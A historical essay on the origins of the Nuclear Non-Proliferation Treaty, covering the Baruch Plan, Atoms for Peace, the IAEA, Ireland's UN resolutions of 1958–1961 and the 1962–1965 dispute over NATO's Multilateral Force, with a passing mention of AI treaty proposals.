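# The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: its negotiation from 1961 to 1970, its compliance record, and its lessons for an AI treaty

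## Nuclear technology and the first attempts to control it, 1945–1957

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not have them. Diplomats negotiated it during the 1960s, and it entered into force in March 1970. It divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. The first group is the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), with Russia now in the Soviet Union's place. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass the weapons on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, open their civil nuclear industries to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and keep the right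 to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. People who want a treaty to restrain artificial intelligence often cite the NPT as a precedent.

The bargain rests on the awkward fact that nuclear power and nuclear bombs need the same materials and largely the same facilities. In 1946 governments began arguing about how to handle this, and by 1957 they had tried two very different approaches.

### Why the material is the hard part

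In a nuclear bomb, a neutron splits the nucleus of an atom, releasing more neutrons that split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Very few substances, called fissile materials, can sustain this reaction fast enough to explode. The two that matter in practice are plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which contains a large share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium must be enriched because only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosion. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor.

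Knowledge of how to build the bomb itself proved a weak barrier. After the war the United States passed strict laws against sharing nuclear information, in the belief that there was a "secret" it could keep. According to CSSS's *NPT Briefing Book* (2019), a reference work from King's College London, the Soviet test of 1949 and the British test of October 1952 ended that belief. (Espionage helped the Soviet effort, which is another reason not to rely on secrets.)

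The material for a bomb was harder to get than the knowledge. In the speech now called *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the first UN talks on atomic energy, roughly estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, while one that seized a working plant might need only 12 months. The comparison is imperfect because Baruch assumed that the basic know-how would have spread by the time there were such plants to seize. The size of the plants is better evidence. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a March 1946 study by American officials and scientists, said that the uranium separation works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were huge and used a great deal of power. It correctly added that this was "not a law of nature".

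Oak Ridge was enriching uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. The isotopes of an element are chemically identical, so engineers have to separate them by their slight difference in mass. In gaseous diffusion, the first method to reach commercial scale, pumps push a uranium gas through porous tubes, and the lighter molecules get through a little faster. Each pass gains very little, so a plant needs many stages. CSSS gives figures of roughly 1,200 for reactor fuel and 4,000 for weapons, with hundreds of megawatts of electricity to run them. A gas centrifuge spins the same gas in a fast cylinder, so that the heavier molecules drift to the wall and the lighter gas at the centre moves on to the next machine. Centrifuges need far less electricity, and most newer plants use them.

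The common type of power reactor runs on uranium enriched to about 3 per cent. A weapon takes about 90 per cent, as do most submarine reactors. A state that makes its own reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment work needed for weapons uranium. Ignoring losses, a plant that starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, must remove about 767 of the 993 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 3 per cent. It has to remove only about 225 more to reach 90 per cent. The extra stages needed for weapons uranium are many but small, because so little gas is left to process. According to CSSS, moving from 0.7 to 1 per cent can take as much effort as moving from 10 to 90.

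Any reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel also makes plutonium, because some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into it. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so it can be separated from the used fuel chemically, a process called reprocessing. Used fuel is intensely radioactive, which makes reprocessing difficult. Operators first store the fuel until the radiation has fallen, then chop the fuel assemblies into short sections and dissolve them in nitric acid. They run the solution through columns of solvent, from which uranium and plutonium emerge as nitrates, and purify the two products. The recovered plutonium can be used as reactor fuel or, if its mix of isotopes is suitable, in bombs.

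A bomb requires little nuclear material by industrial standards. IAEA inspectors later settled on 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. Extracting 25 kg of uranium-235 would take about three and a half tonnes of natural uranium if no uranium-235 were wasted, a trivial amount for a country that runs nuclear power stations.

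Both routes to a bomb therefore use plants that also have an ordinary civil purpose. A government can openly build an enrichment plant to fuel its reactors, or a reprocessing plant to recycle their fuel. It will then be close to having a weapon without having done anything that only a weapons programme would require. At Calder Hall, Britain's first nuclear power station, which opened in 1956, the same reactors produced electricity for the public and plutonium that the military could use.

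### The Baruch Plan

The Americans who first studied how to control nuclear technology recognized this overlap. Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the work, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was among their advisers. They considered an agreement under which nations could run reactors for heat and power but could not put the plutonium into bombs. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they concluded that no system of inspection could give reasonable security against diversion, because inspectors would be policing rivals who suspected each other of cheating and had the means to cheat first.

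Acheson and Lilienthal's group proposed taking the dangerous activities away from nations and giving them to an international authority. Inspectors would then no longer have to prove what a uranium mine was for. When countries may mine uranium for peaceful ends, an inspector who finds a mine still has to find out where the ore is going. Under the group's plan, any mine not run by the authority would be a violation, whatever its owner said about it. The same would hold for reactors that make plutonium. The group also wanted the authority to do research and run its own plants, because it thought an agency that only did policing would fall behind the technology and fail to attract good scientists.

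Baruch took this scheme to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Under his version, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity potentially dangerous to world security, license and inspect all the others, and hold a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Baruch also called for swift and certain punishment of violators, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) describes this as going well beyond what Acheson and Lilienthal had proposed. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the whole system of control was working.

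Moscow wanted the reverse order, with a ban on the weapons first, and it wanted nuclear plants to stay under national control. Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counter-proposal five days after Baruch spoke. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's papers that show the Soviet position shifting somewhat that autumn. In October a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification itself. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection, but placed it within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. At the end of December the Commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could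 block it. Debate continued into 1948, though OSTI's *international control*, a page of the US Department of Energy's history of the period, describes the plan as having failed by early 1947.

A compromise on the veto probably would not have saved the plan, although much of the argument at the time was about it. The more basic disagreement was over the order of steps. The Americans would not give up their bombs until they trusted the controls, and the Soviet leaders would not submit to controls while only the Americans had bombs. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build his own bomb. Four decades later, Gromyko was sure that Stalin would never have abandoned the programme and that Stalin had expected Truman to keep the American bombs. A memory that old may be unreliable, but the date of the programme supports it.

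### Atoms for Peace

By 1953 the United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly to bargain with. New uranium deposits in Canada, Australia and the United States were also undermining Western control of the ore. On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions since 1945, but that the Soviet Union now had the bomb as well, and that the knowledge would in time reach other countries, "possibly all others".

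In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a kind of bank. A new international agency would guard the material and lend it out for use in electricity, medicine and agriculture. He recommended the idea partly because it could start without a worldwide system of inspection, the issue on which the 1946 talks had failed. The plan also had an arms-control purpose. David Fischer, a diplomat who helped negotiate the IAEA's founding Statute, recalls in *Looking back* that the chief aim was to reduce American and Soviet stocks until neither side had enough for a surprise knock-out blow.

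That part of the scheme was never carried out. Instead, the United States exported civil nuclear technology on a large scale. Congress changed the law in 1954 so that the government could share what it had previously withheld, and Washington began signing bilateral agreements to supply information, equipment and material. Other governments generally preferred dealing directly with the United States to applying through an international body, and the United States checked the use of its exports under the same agreements. This left the agency that was supposed to be at the centre of the scheme with little to do even before it opened.

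Critics blame the programme for much of the proliferation that followed. The lecture notes *International Nuclear Controls* (2021) make the charge in a severe form, arguing that Eisenhower's planners worried about a massive Soviet arsenal, overlooked the danger of a few bombs in the hands of smaller states, and so promoted dual-use technology around the world and brought proliferation closer. The charge has considerable merit, because reactors and trained engineers did reach countries that would otherwise have waited longer for them, but how much longer is harder to say. Britain was building Calder Hall without waiting for American help, and other suppliers with uranium to sell might have attached fewer conditions than Washington did. The programme probably sped up the spread of civil technology by some years, and it also established the practice of attaching promises of peaceful use, and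 some checking, to nuclear exports.

### What the IAEA could and could not do

Negotiations on the new agency began in 1954. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) reports that 82 states took part in the final conference on the agency's Statute, all supported the text, and 70 signed it on 26 October 1956. The Statute came into force on 29 July 1957.

The agency had two jobs that were in tension. It was to promote nuclear energy around the world and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help did not further any military purpose. To do the second, it would apply safeguards, which are accounting, measurement and inspection to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. These powers were strong on paper. Under the IAEA Statute, inspectors have access at all times to the places, records and people they need to account for safeguarded material. The agency can approve or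 reject a country's reprocessing method and require the country to deposit surplus fissile material with it to prevent stockpiling. If inspectors find a violation, the Board of Governors, the agency's executive body, must call on the state to correct it and must report it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The agency's own penalties are modest. It can cut off assistance, ask for its material back and suspend a persistent offender's membership.

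The weakness of these powers was that they applied only to projects that the agency itself supplied or for which the states concerned asked for safeguards. A country that mined its own uranium and built its own reactor did not have to accept inspections, even if it was a member. Nor did members have to promise not to make nuclear weapons. The agency did not use its safeguards until 1959, when Japan bought Canadian uranium through it for a research reactor.

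The IAEA's design was closer to Moscow's position in the 1946 debate than to Washington's. CSSS traces it to the Soviet concept of that year, in which nuclear plants stay under national ownership, subject to international checks. Acheson and Lilienthal had judged that arrangement unworkable as a sole means of control, but governments adopted it because it was the one they could agree on.

### Who had the bomb in 1957

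When the agency opened, only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested nuclear weapons. France's programme was the most advanced among America's other allies.

American weapons were by then spread much more widely than that list suggests. The National Security Archive's *United States Secretly Deployed Nuclear Bombs In 27 Countries and Territories* (1999) gives the total for the whole Cold War, based on a declassified Pentagon history. Several of the deployments date from the first half of the 1950s, and a press report reposted by Global Policy Forum describes some of them. The United States sent complete weapons to Morocco before it sent them to Britain, and one official document advised against telling France, which then governed most of Morocco. It kept others on Okinawa from about 1954 or 1955. In Japan itself, where opposition to nuclear weapons was strongest, it stored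 bombs without the uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear explosion.

In Europe, the arrangements went beyond storage. American forces kept custody of the warheads, but allied armies received artillery that could fire them. Under what officials called "dual key" control, the American president would have to release the warhead and the allied commander would have to release the gun. The Soviet Union objected in 1956 and 1957 to American nuclear weapons in West Germany and proposed a ban on the use of nuclear weapons in Central Europe. Its objection grew into a central dispute in the later treaty talks. The Western disarmament proposals of August 1957, however, left room for the United States to hand control of its weapons to NATO allies, who could then use them against an armed attack, according to *International Nuclear Controls*.

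## The Irish resolutions at the United Nations, 1958–1961

Frank Aiken, Ireland's Minister for External Affairs, took up the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in the autumn of 1958, as the United States was preparing to place more of its weapons within reach of its allies. NATO leaders had agreed in December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to stockpile American warheads in Europe. Over four sessions of the General Assembly, Aiken tried to get the nuclear powers to agree not to give their weapons to other countries, and the other countries to promise not to make any. The NATO stocks caused most of his trouble, because he needed wording that ruled out giving the weapons away but that governments with American warheads on their soil could accept.

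### 1958: a vote on one paragraph

On 17 October 1958, Aiken put two proposals to the First Committee, where the Assembly debates disarmament. One was a draft resolution to set up a commission that would study the danger of nuclear weapons spreading and recommend measures a year later. The other was a set of amendments to a resolution on nuclear testing sponsored by the United States and sixteen other states. Under the amendments, while test-ban talks and any resulting suspension of tests lasted, the states in the talks would not supply nuclear weapons to others, and states that did not already make them would not start.

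Aiken (1958) argued in *Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken* that the danger would grow much faster than the number of nuclear states. The existing powers had great cities to lose and rivals who could retaliate, while later owners might have less to lose and be tempted by a brief advantage over a neighbour. Revolutionary groups would eventually get the bomb too. Aiken warned that one Hiroshima-type weapon used in a local quarrel could set off a general war.

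He also answered four objections. The first was that he was dividing sovereign states into "haves" and "have nots", and he replied that a state loses no sovereignty by choosing to refrain. He thought the harm to alliances was hypothetical, since no nuclear power had yet needed to hand its weapons to an ally. He argued that a test ban would not be enough by itself, because a capable state could stockpile untested bombs or get them from a friendly one. He admitted that the fourth objection, that nobody could detect a secret transfer, had more substance. But he argued that self-interest would discourage such transfers, because a government that gives away bombs gives away some of its own power and would be disgraced if anyone found out.

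The Americans were not persuaded. In a telegram of 24 October, the US State Department (1958) told its UN mission to agree with Aiken's aims but to say that the United States could not accept an obligation that nobody could verify, and that limits on nuclear weapons had to be part of wider disarmament. It also gave a reason that the mission could not use in public. The planned NATO stocks would expose Washington to the charge that it was spreading nuclear weapons itself, even with the warheads in American custody. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, wanted an argument that would not make his country appear to favour proliferation.

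Aiken settled for a vote on a single paragraph of his draft resolution, which recognized that more nuclear states would mean more tension and make disarmament harder. The committee adopted it on 31 October by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions. The Soviet bloc voted in favour and Western-aligned countries abstained, according to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*, a historian's account with Irish documents. Aiken then withdrew the rest of the draft, as he confirmed to the Irish parliament the following May in the Oireachtas record *Nuclear Disarmament* (1959).

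### 1959 and 1960: East and West change places

In 1958 Aiken had asked the nuclear powers not to supply weapons to other states. His drafts for 1959 called for an international agreement under which the nuclear powers would refrain from "handing over the control of such weapons" and other states would refrain from manufacturing them. The word "control", which became central to the campaign, meant that a nuclear power could station its weapons in an allied country as long as it kept the power to decide on their use.

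He explained his thinking to the US embassy in Dublin, which reported it in the US State Department's *Irish Draft Resolution on Nuclear Club* (1959). He wanted France, which had not yet tested a bomb, to be the fourth and last member of the nuclear club. He believed that Moscow would accept an agreement and keep it, because the agreement would give Moscow an excuse to refuse weapons to China, East Germany and Poland. He said that no inspection system could be perfect and that the American position on inspection was too rigid to lead to anything. At home, opposition politicians complained that a tiny country had no business in such matters.

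The resolution Aiken put to the General Assembly in autumn 1959 was much weaker than his ambitions. Noel Dorr, a former junior member of the Irish delegation, recalls the campaign in *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament* (2010). By his account, the resolution only suggested that a new disarmament committee consider how to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and whether an agreement with inspection was feasible. It required nothing of nuclear or non-nuclear states in the meantime. Lodge told Washington in *Irish Disarmament Resolution* (1959) that he had promised Aiken American support on the understanding that the text only referred the question to the ten-member disarmament group.

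On 20 November 1959, the Assembly adopted the Irish draft as resolution 1380 by 68 votes to none, with 12 abstentions. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1959) shows that East and West had switched positions. The Soviet Union and its allies now abstained, along with France, Peru and China, which was then represented by the government on Taiwan. The Soviet bloc probably objected that an agreement limited to control of nuclear weapons would leave American ones in West Germany, an objection it raised openly two years later.

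In 1960 Aiken proposed a more demanding resolution and brought in Ghana, Japan, Mexico and Morocco as co-sponsors. Under it, all governments were to make every effort to reach a permanent agreement. Until they did, the nuclear powers would voluntarily refrain from giving other states control of their weapons or the information needed to make them, and other states would refrain from making or acquiring such weapons.

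Washington objected to this even as a temporary and voluntary measure. In a November telegram, the US State Department (1960) conceded that a promise about "control" did not strictly conflict with future NATO sharing arrangements, but it doubted that it could later rely on this distinction, which it called "artificial". It also objected to moral commitments with no time limit or means of verification, saying they would set a bad precedent for other disarmament talks. Finally, it wanted to use Soviet anxiety about new nuclear states as pressure for a verified halt to the production of fissile material. Moscow would have less reason to accept a halt if an Irish resolution eased that anxiety.

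Britain had planned to vote in favour, apparently because of the same distinction. It changed its mind that month and told the US State Department (1960) that a split vote would suggest a split in NATO policy. NATO members split anyway when the Assembly adopted resolution 1576 on 20 December by 68 votes to none, with 26 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1960) lists ten NATO members among the abstainers, including the United States, Britain and France, while Canada, Denmark, Iceland and Norway voted in favour. The Soviet bloc also voted in favour, although the UN General Assembly's records show that Bulgaria had told the First Committee it preferred a Polish draft.

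### 1961: the meaning of "control"

Two things had improved Aiken's chances by the autumn of 1961. John F. Kennedy's administration was more willing to work with him than Eisenhower's had been, and the American and Soviet governments had each published disarmament proposals that allowed for steps against the spread of nuclear weapons before general disarmament. Aiken therefore dropped the temporary measures and asked for a treaty.

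His preliminary draft of August was blunt. Ambassador Grant Stockdale (1961) sent it to Washington in *Sixteenth Session Irish Item on Preventing Wider Dissemination of Nuclear Weapons*. The preamble referred to control, but the operative part, which sets out what states are asked to do, did not. The wording changed a good deal before December:

| Text | Nuclear states | Other states | Inspection |
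|---|---|---|---|
| Irish amendments, October 1958 | Not to supply weapons during test-ban talks or a suspension of tests | Not to start making them | None |
| Irish draft, August 1961 | Not to give weapons to non-nuclear states | Not to accept or make them | All to assist it |
| Canadian redraft, October 1961 | Not to relinquish control of weapons | Not to accept or make them | All to assist it |
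| Resolution 1665, December 1961 | Not to relinquish control or pass on information needed for manufacture | Not to make weapons or otherwise acquire control of them | In the preamble only |

NATO governments did much of the bargaining over these words among themselves. On 11 October, according to a report from Paris to the US State Department (1961), the American representative told the NATO Council that his government would vote for the Irish text if Aiken accepted some amendments. NATO's Secretary General, Dirk Stikker, Belgium and the Netherlands objected that non-nuclear allies would be promising not to "accept" nuclear weapons while their forces prepared to use American ones.

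At the Council's next discussion, on 25 October, the American representative suggested that the allies get round this by privately recording their view that the Irish resolution was compatible with the warhead stocks and with any future multinational force. Most of them refused. According to the cable that the US State Department (1961) received, Stikker thought it wrong to vote for a text with moral implications while holding a mental reservation. Britain proposed inserting "control of" after "accept", to distinguish stationing weapons on a country's territory from giving that country the power to fire them. With that change, nearly all the allies would support the text, although France and Portugal still intended to abstain.

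The Americans could have explained their interpretation publicly in New York, but changing the text was safer. Their mission there had warned the US State Department (1961) that a public explanation might open the whole question of NATO sharing to debate and make Washington look disingenuous. On 13 November Adlai Stevenson (1961), now the American ambassador to the UN, reported that the Irish had replaced "control" with "possession". His delegation had told them this would cause difficulties, presumably because an ally might seem to possess a warhead stored at its own base. The final text went back to "control".

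The United States came to support the resolution mainly because the new administration had changed policy, not because of the wording alone. A year earlier American officials had called the distinction artificial, and by late October they were arguing that the Irish text was compatible with NATO's arrangements even without the British change. The amendment mattered because it won the support of the reluctant allies, and American officials feared that without the amendment the resolution would weaken support for NATO's defence effort in Europe.

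The Irish moved the reference to inspection into the preamble "in deference to the Soviet Union", according to *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a confidential report to Dublin by Seán Ronan, the Irish official who handled the negotiations (Ronan, 1961). Diplomats also used "control", as in "inspection and control", to mean checking that states kept their promises. Ronan had told the Americans that the nuclear powers could not agree on what checks to accept, so a clause binding everyone would block any action.

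The Soviet bloc did not get its way on the stationing of weapons abroad. Its spokesman in the committee, the foreign minister of Ukraine, supported the resolution but saw no difference between moving nuclear weapons to another country's territory and giving up control of them. He also attacked West Germany at length. A rule that denied West Germany control of nuclear weapons was probably worth having even if American warheads stayed where they were. India's delegate also supported the resolution but complained that it did not go far enough. He worried that the treaty would have to wait for general disarmament, by which time more countries might have the bomb.

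Aiken had always claimed that his plan could work without perfect inspection, because keeping the agreement would be in every state's interest. In the US State Department's *Article by Mr. Aiken on Preventing Wider Dissemination of Nuclear Weapons* (1961), a diplomat at the Dublin embassy objected that if this were so clearly true, nobody would need an agreement, and if it were not, everybody would need inspection. The objection is a little too simple, because a government may be willing to go without the bomb only if its neighbours do the same, which makes a mutual promise useful. But that government still has to believe its neighbours, and Aiken had no good answer to how it could check on them.

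### Adoption without a vote

By the end of November, only France was preventing unanimity. The French delegation told Ronan that it admired the initiative but would have to abstain from any vote. He suggested that adoption by acclamation, in which the chairman declares a text approved without counting votes, might make France's position easier. The French agreed "with some reluctance". Víctor Belaúnde of Peru, a former president of the Assembly, then proposed this in the committee. Nobody objected, and the chairman declared the draft adopted. The General Assembly adopted it in the same way on 4 December 1961, as resolution 1665.

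Dorr, who was in the hall, later described this as true unanimity, which leaves no room for reservations. Ronan's report, written the next day, shows that the unanimity was partly procedural, because France still held its earlier view and the Irish had found a way for it to avoid saying so.

### The Swedish alternative

On the same day the Assembly adopted a Swedish proposal as resolution 1664, by 58 votes to 10 with 23 abstentions. In it, Sweden and seven co-sponsors asked the UN Secretary-General to find out on what conditions countries without nuclear weapons might promise not to make or acquire them, and to refuse to receive them "in their territories on behalf of any other country". The texts of both resolutions appear in the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions adopted on reports of the First Committee* (1961). The Secretary-General was to report by 1 April 1962, and an addendum to his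 report, the United Nations' *Report of the Acting Secretary-General on the Inquiry* (1962), followed a day after that deadline.

Any country that promised not to receive nuclear weapons would have had to give up the NATO stocks on its soil. The United States, Britain, France and seven other NATO members voted against the proposal in committee, while Canada, Denmark, Iceland and Norway again broke with the alliance and supported it. Ireland also voted for it but declined to co-sponsor it. Ronan explained that Ireland could not ask non-nuclear countries to turn away nuclear-armed allies whose forces they might want on their soil.

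The two resolutions also gave non-nuclear states very different roles. Aiken wanted experts from the nuclear powers to draft the treaty and those powers to sign it before other states joined. Under the Swedish approach, non-nuclear states would first set out what they wanted in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. Aiken's method was the more practical way to get Washington and Moscow to agree, but it didn't address what non-nuclear states would receive, and they raised the issue again once there was an actual treaty to sign.

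### What resolution 1665 left out

Resolution 1665 was short and not binding. It called on states to use their "best endeavours" to conclude an international agreement, and its preamble referred to one "subject to inspection and control", but it set no deadline, named no forum for the talks and did not specify who would inspect what. It also did not require the nuclear powers to disarm, or even to negotiate about disarmament. India's delegate said that his support did not mean accepting that those powers could go on making nuclear weapons indefinitely. Later summaries tend to credit the resolution with more than it contains. Security Council Report's *A/RES/1665 (XVI)* (1961), a web page by a research organization that follows the UN, describes it as a call for legally binding commitments, comprehensive safeguards and the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons.

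The text also did not define "control", though much of the agreement depended on that word. An Irish cabinet paper, the Wilson Center's *Extract from Memo. for Govt. dated 13/11/1964* (1964), says that its drafters deliberately limited the resolution to transfers of control to avoid interfering with existing alliances. By then the United States and Britain were citing the resolution as proof that a proposed NATO nuclear fleet, the Multilateral Force, would be permissible, while the Soviet Union insisted that no treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons could be compatible with the fleet.

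## The dispute over NATO nuclear weapons, 1962–1966

The United States put forward the first full draft of a non-proliferation treaty on 17 August 1965, three years and eight months after the Irish resolution. Part of the delay came about because the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC), the Geneva body in which governments later negotiated the treaty, first met in March 1962 and spent much of that year on rival American and Soviet plans for general disarmament. Most of the delay came from a dispute over whether the Multilateral Force (MLF) would stop nuclear weapons from spreading, as the United States thought, or spread them, as the Soviet Union thought. The MLF was an American proposal for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews of mixed nationality.

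The disagreement was already plain in April 1963, when the American Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, gave the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a draft treaty of three articles. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017), a history by an American arms-control official then working at NATO, reports that an accompanying paper said either alliance could still create a multilateral nuclear force. Dobrynin replied that any such force would be the first step towards proliferation.

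### How the fleet would have worked

The Eisenhower administration first offered NATO a nuclear force in December 1960, made up of five submarines with Polaris missiles. In February 1963 Kennedy switched the plan to surface ships. According to a mock obituary of the Multilateral Force (MLF) in the *New York Times*, Admiral Hyman Rickover had by then talked him out of letting foreign crews aboard American nuclear submarines. The obituary is included in NATO's document collection *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2018).

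The resulting plan was for 25 ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, at a cost of about $5 billion. Four or more allies would own the fleet jointly, and each ship would have a crew from several navies, so that no country could withdraw its share or use it alone. Firing a missile would require an order from the American president and the agreement of the leaders of at least two other owner countries, under a procedure that nobody had yet worked out. The allies would thus have some say over a launch, but even together they could not launch a missile without the United States.

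Washington hoped that a share in the missiles would reassure Europeans, many of whom had doubted since Sputnik that an American president would risk his own cities to defend theirs. American planners also hoped to keep France from building its own nuclear force and eventually to persuade Britain to give one up. They reasoned that if those two national forces disappeared, no West German government would be tempted to build a third.

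West Germany mattered most. It had a fast-growing economy and the second-largest armed forces in NATO, but no nuclear weapons. Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, a Russian history of the talks, quotes the former West German defence minister Franz Josef Strauss as calling nuclear weapons the "decisive criterion of sovereignty". The quotation comes from a Soviet news agency, which had reason to pick his most alarming words. The MLF would give the Germans a visible part in nuclear defence while keeping them under an American veto. They were so keen that they offered to pay 40 per cent of the cost, the same share as the United States, which alarmed several of the allies the fleet was meant to reassure.

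### Why Moscow called it proliferation

Soviet officials objected that West German sailors would be working alongside nuclear missiles. They also doubted that the American veto would last. Dobrynin predicted in 1963 that the West Germans would begin by trying to replace unanimous decisions with majority ones. The worry had some basis, because some supporters of a united Europe, including Jean Monnet, wanted the fleet to eventually become a European force, which might have no American veto.

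Nikita Khrushchev seems to have been less worried about NATO's nuclear arrangements in private than his diplomats were in public. In October 1963 he told his Warsaw Pact allies that he would not oppose them if a non-proliferation treaty constrained West Germany. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, protested and demanded an explicit ban on multilateral forces. A year later Gomułka told his party's central committee that Khrushchev had believed the fleet might help, by binding West Germany to the United States and making a German national force less likely. The Americans made a similar argument. Gomułka was explaining why Khrushchev had deserved to fall from power, so he may have exaggerated, but the 1963 message supports his account.

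The Polish and East German complaints had some effect. Within weeks Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, warned Kennedy of "dire consequences" if West Germany got access to nuclear weapons. But he also said Moscow would sign a treaty if Washington dropped the MLF. After Khrushchev's fall in October 1964, the Warsaw Pact governments pressed his successors, Alexei Kosygin and Leonid Brezhnev, to take a harder line.

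### What changed in Washington

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, two days after Khrushchev lost office. The State Department's *Draft Position Paper*, written earlier that year, had warned that a Chinese test could come at any time. It added that at least three or four more states could decide to build a bomb and be confident of succeeding.

In November President Lyndon Johnson set up a committee on nuclear proliferation under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence. Its report of January 1965 urged the United States to conclude a non-proliferation treaty and begin talks with Moscow on limiting strategic weapons. Selezneva judges that the report did not change policy immediately but that many of its ideas guided later policy. The American draft treaty supports the first point, because it still left room for the MLF seven months after the report.

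By then the fleet was already in trouble, mainly because the allies could not agree on it. In the autumn of 1964 Chancellor Ludwig Erhard suggested, first privately and then in public, that West Germany and the United States might share nuclear weapons on their own if NATO could not settle on a plan. This confirmed the fears of those who saw the MLF as a German project. France lobbied against it. Britain's new Labour government proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force (ANF) instead, made up mostly of British bombers and of British and American submarines, with a mixed-crew element for the non-nuclear allies. Strauss joked that this proposal had sunk the MLF, though neither fleet had been built. Johnson concluded that no version would satisfy both the Germans and the British.

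In December 1964, Johnson told his officials to stop pressing the allies on the MLF. He leaked the classified instructions to a newspaper so that both the Soviet government and the MLF's supporters in the State Department would understand his position. Congress was also unlikely to approve the fleet, since it would have had to relax the law against transferring nuclear weapons.

In mid-1965 the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, offered the allies a committee in which they could discuss nuclear planning. Officials called this the "software" solution, as opposed to "hardware" such as ships and missiles. The *New York Times* declared the MLF dead that December, after Johnson and Erhard issued a joint statement that did not mention it. Erhard waited until September 1966 to tell Johnson that nobody expected hardware any longer. China's nuclear test and the Gilpatric report probably did more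 to make a treaty seem urgent than to end the MLF. NATO's quarrels would have done much to end it anyway.

### The two drafts of 1965

The American draft went to the ENDC with the support of Canada, Italy and Britain. The Soviet Union answered on 24 September with a draft of its own, which it sent to the UN General Assembly. The two texts differed on almost every point that affected NATO:

| Issue | American draft, 17 August 1965 | Soviet draft, 24 September 1965 |
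|---|---|---|
| Transfer | No transfer into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state, directly or through an alliance | No transfer, direct or indirect, into the ownership or control of non-nuclear states or groups of them |
| Control | No action that increases the number of states and organizations with "independent power to use" nuclear weapons | No right for non-nuclear states to "participate in the ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons |
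| Access by allied forces | No separate rule | No transfer of weapons, or of control over their placing and use, to non-nuclear states' troops, even under allied command |
| Effect on the MLF | Allowed while the American veto lasted | Banned |
| Effect on existing NATO stocks | Allowed | Unclear, and possibly banned |

The American text depended on the word "national", because a fleet owned by several countries would not be under the national control of any one of them. The clause on independent power stopped the United States from giving up its veto, since that would have created a new body able to start a nuclear war by itself. But the clause limited only the total number of such bodies. If Britain or France had merged its arsenal into a European force, the total would have stayed the same, and the new force could have fired without American consent. The Soviet Union complained that the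 draft had a loophole big enough for a fleet with hundreds of missiles.

For NATO, the Soviet text had the opposite fault, because a West German pilot with orders to carry an American bomb in wartime could be said to "participate in" its use. Spurgeon Keeny, of the US National Security Council staff, warned in October 1965 that he would read the phrase as prohibiting NATO's existing arrangements unless the two sides clearly agreed otherwise. He also thought Moscow might drop the phrase if Washington dropped the MLF. The note accompanying the Soviet draft supported this view, since it attacked the MLF and the ANF but did not mention the weapons already in Europe. The two governments struck roughly this bargain a year later.

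### Resolution 2028

Each of the two governments also asked the General Assembly to endorse its approach that autumn. The Assembly's First Committee put both of their resolutions aside in favour of a text by the eight members of the ENDC that belonged to neither alliance: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). The Assembly adopted it as resolution 2028 on 19 November 1965 by 93 votes to none, with Cuba, France, Guinea, Pakistan and Romania abstaining. It asked the ENDC to negotiate a treaty on five principles:

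1. The treaty should have no loopholes that would let any state, nuclear or not, spread nuclear weapons directly or indirectly in any form.
2. It should contain an acceptable balance of responsibilities and obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers.
3. It should be a step towards general and complete disarmament, and nuclear disarmament in particular.
4. It should have acceptable and workable provisions to make it effective.
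5. It should not affect the right of groups of states to make regional treaties keeping their territories free of nuclear weapons.

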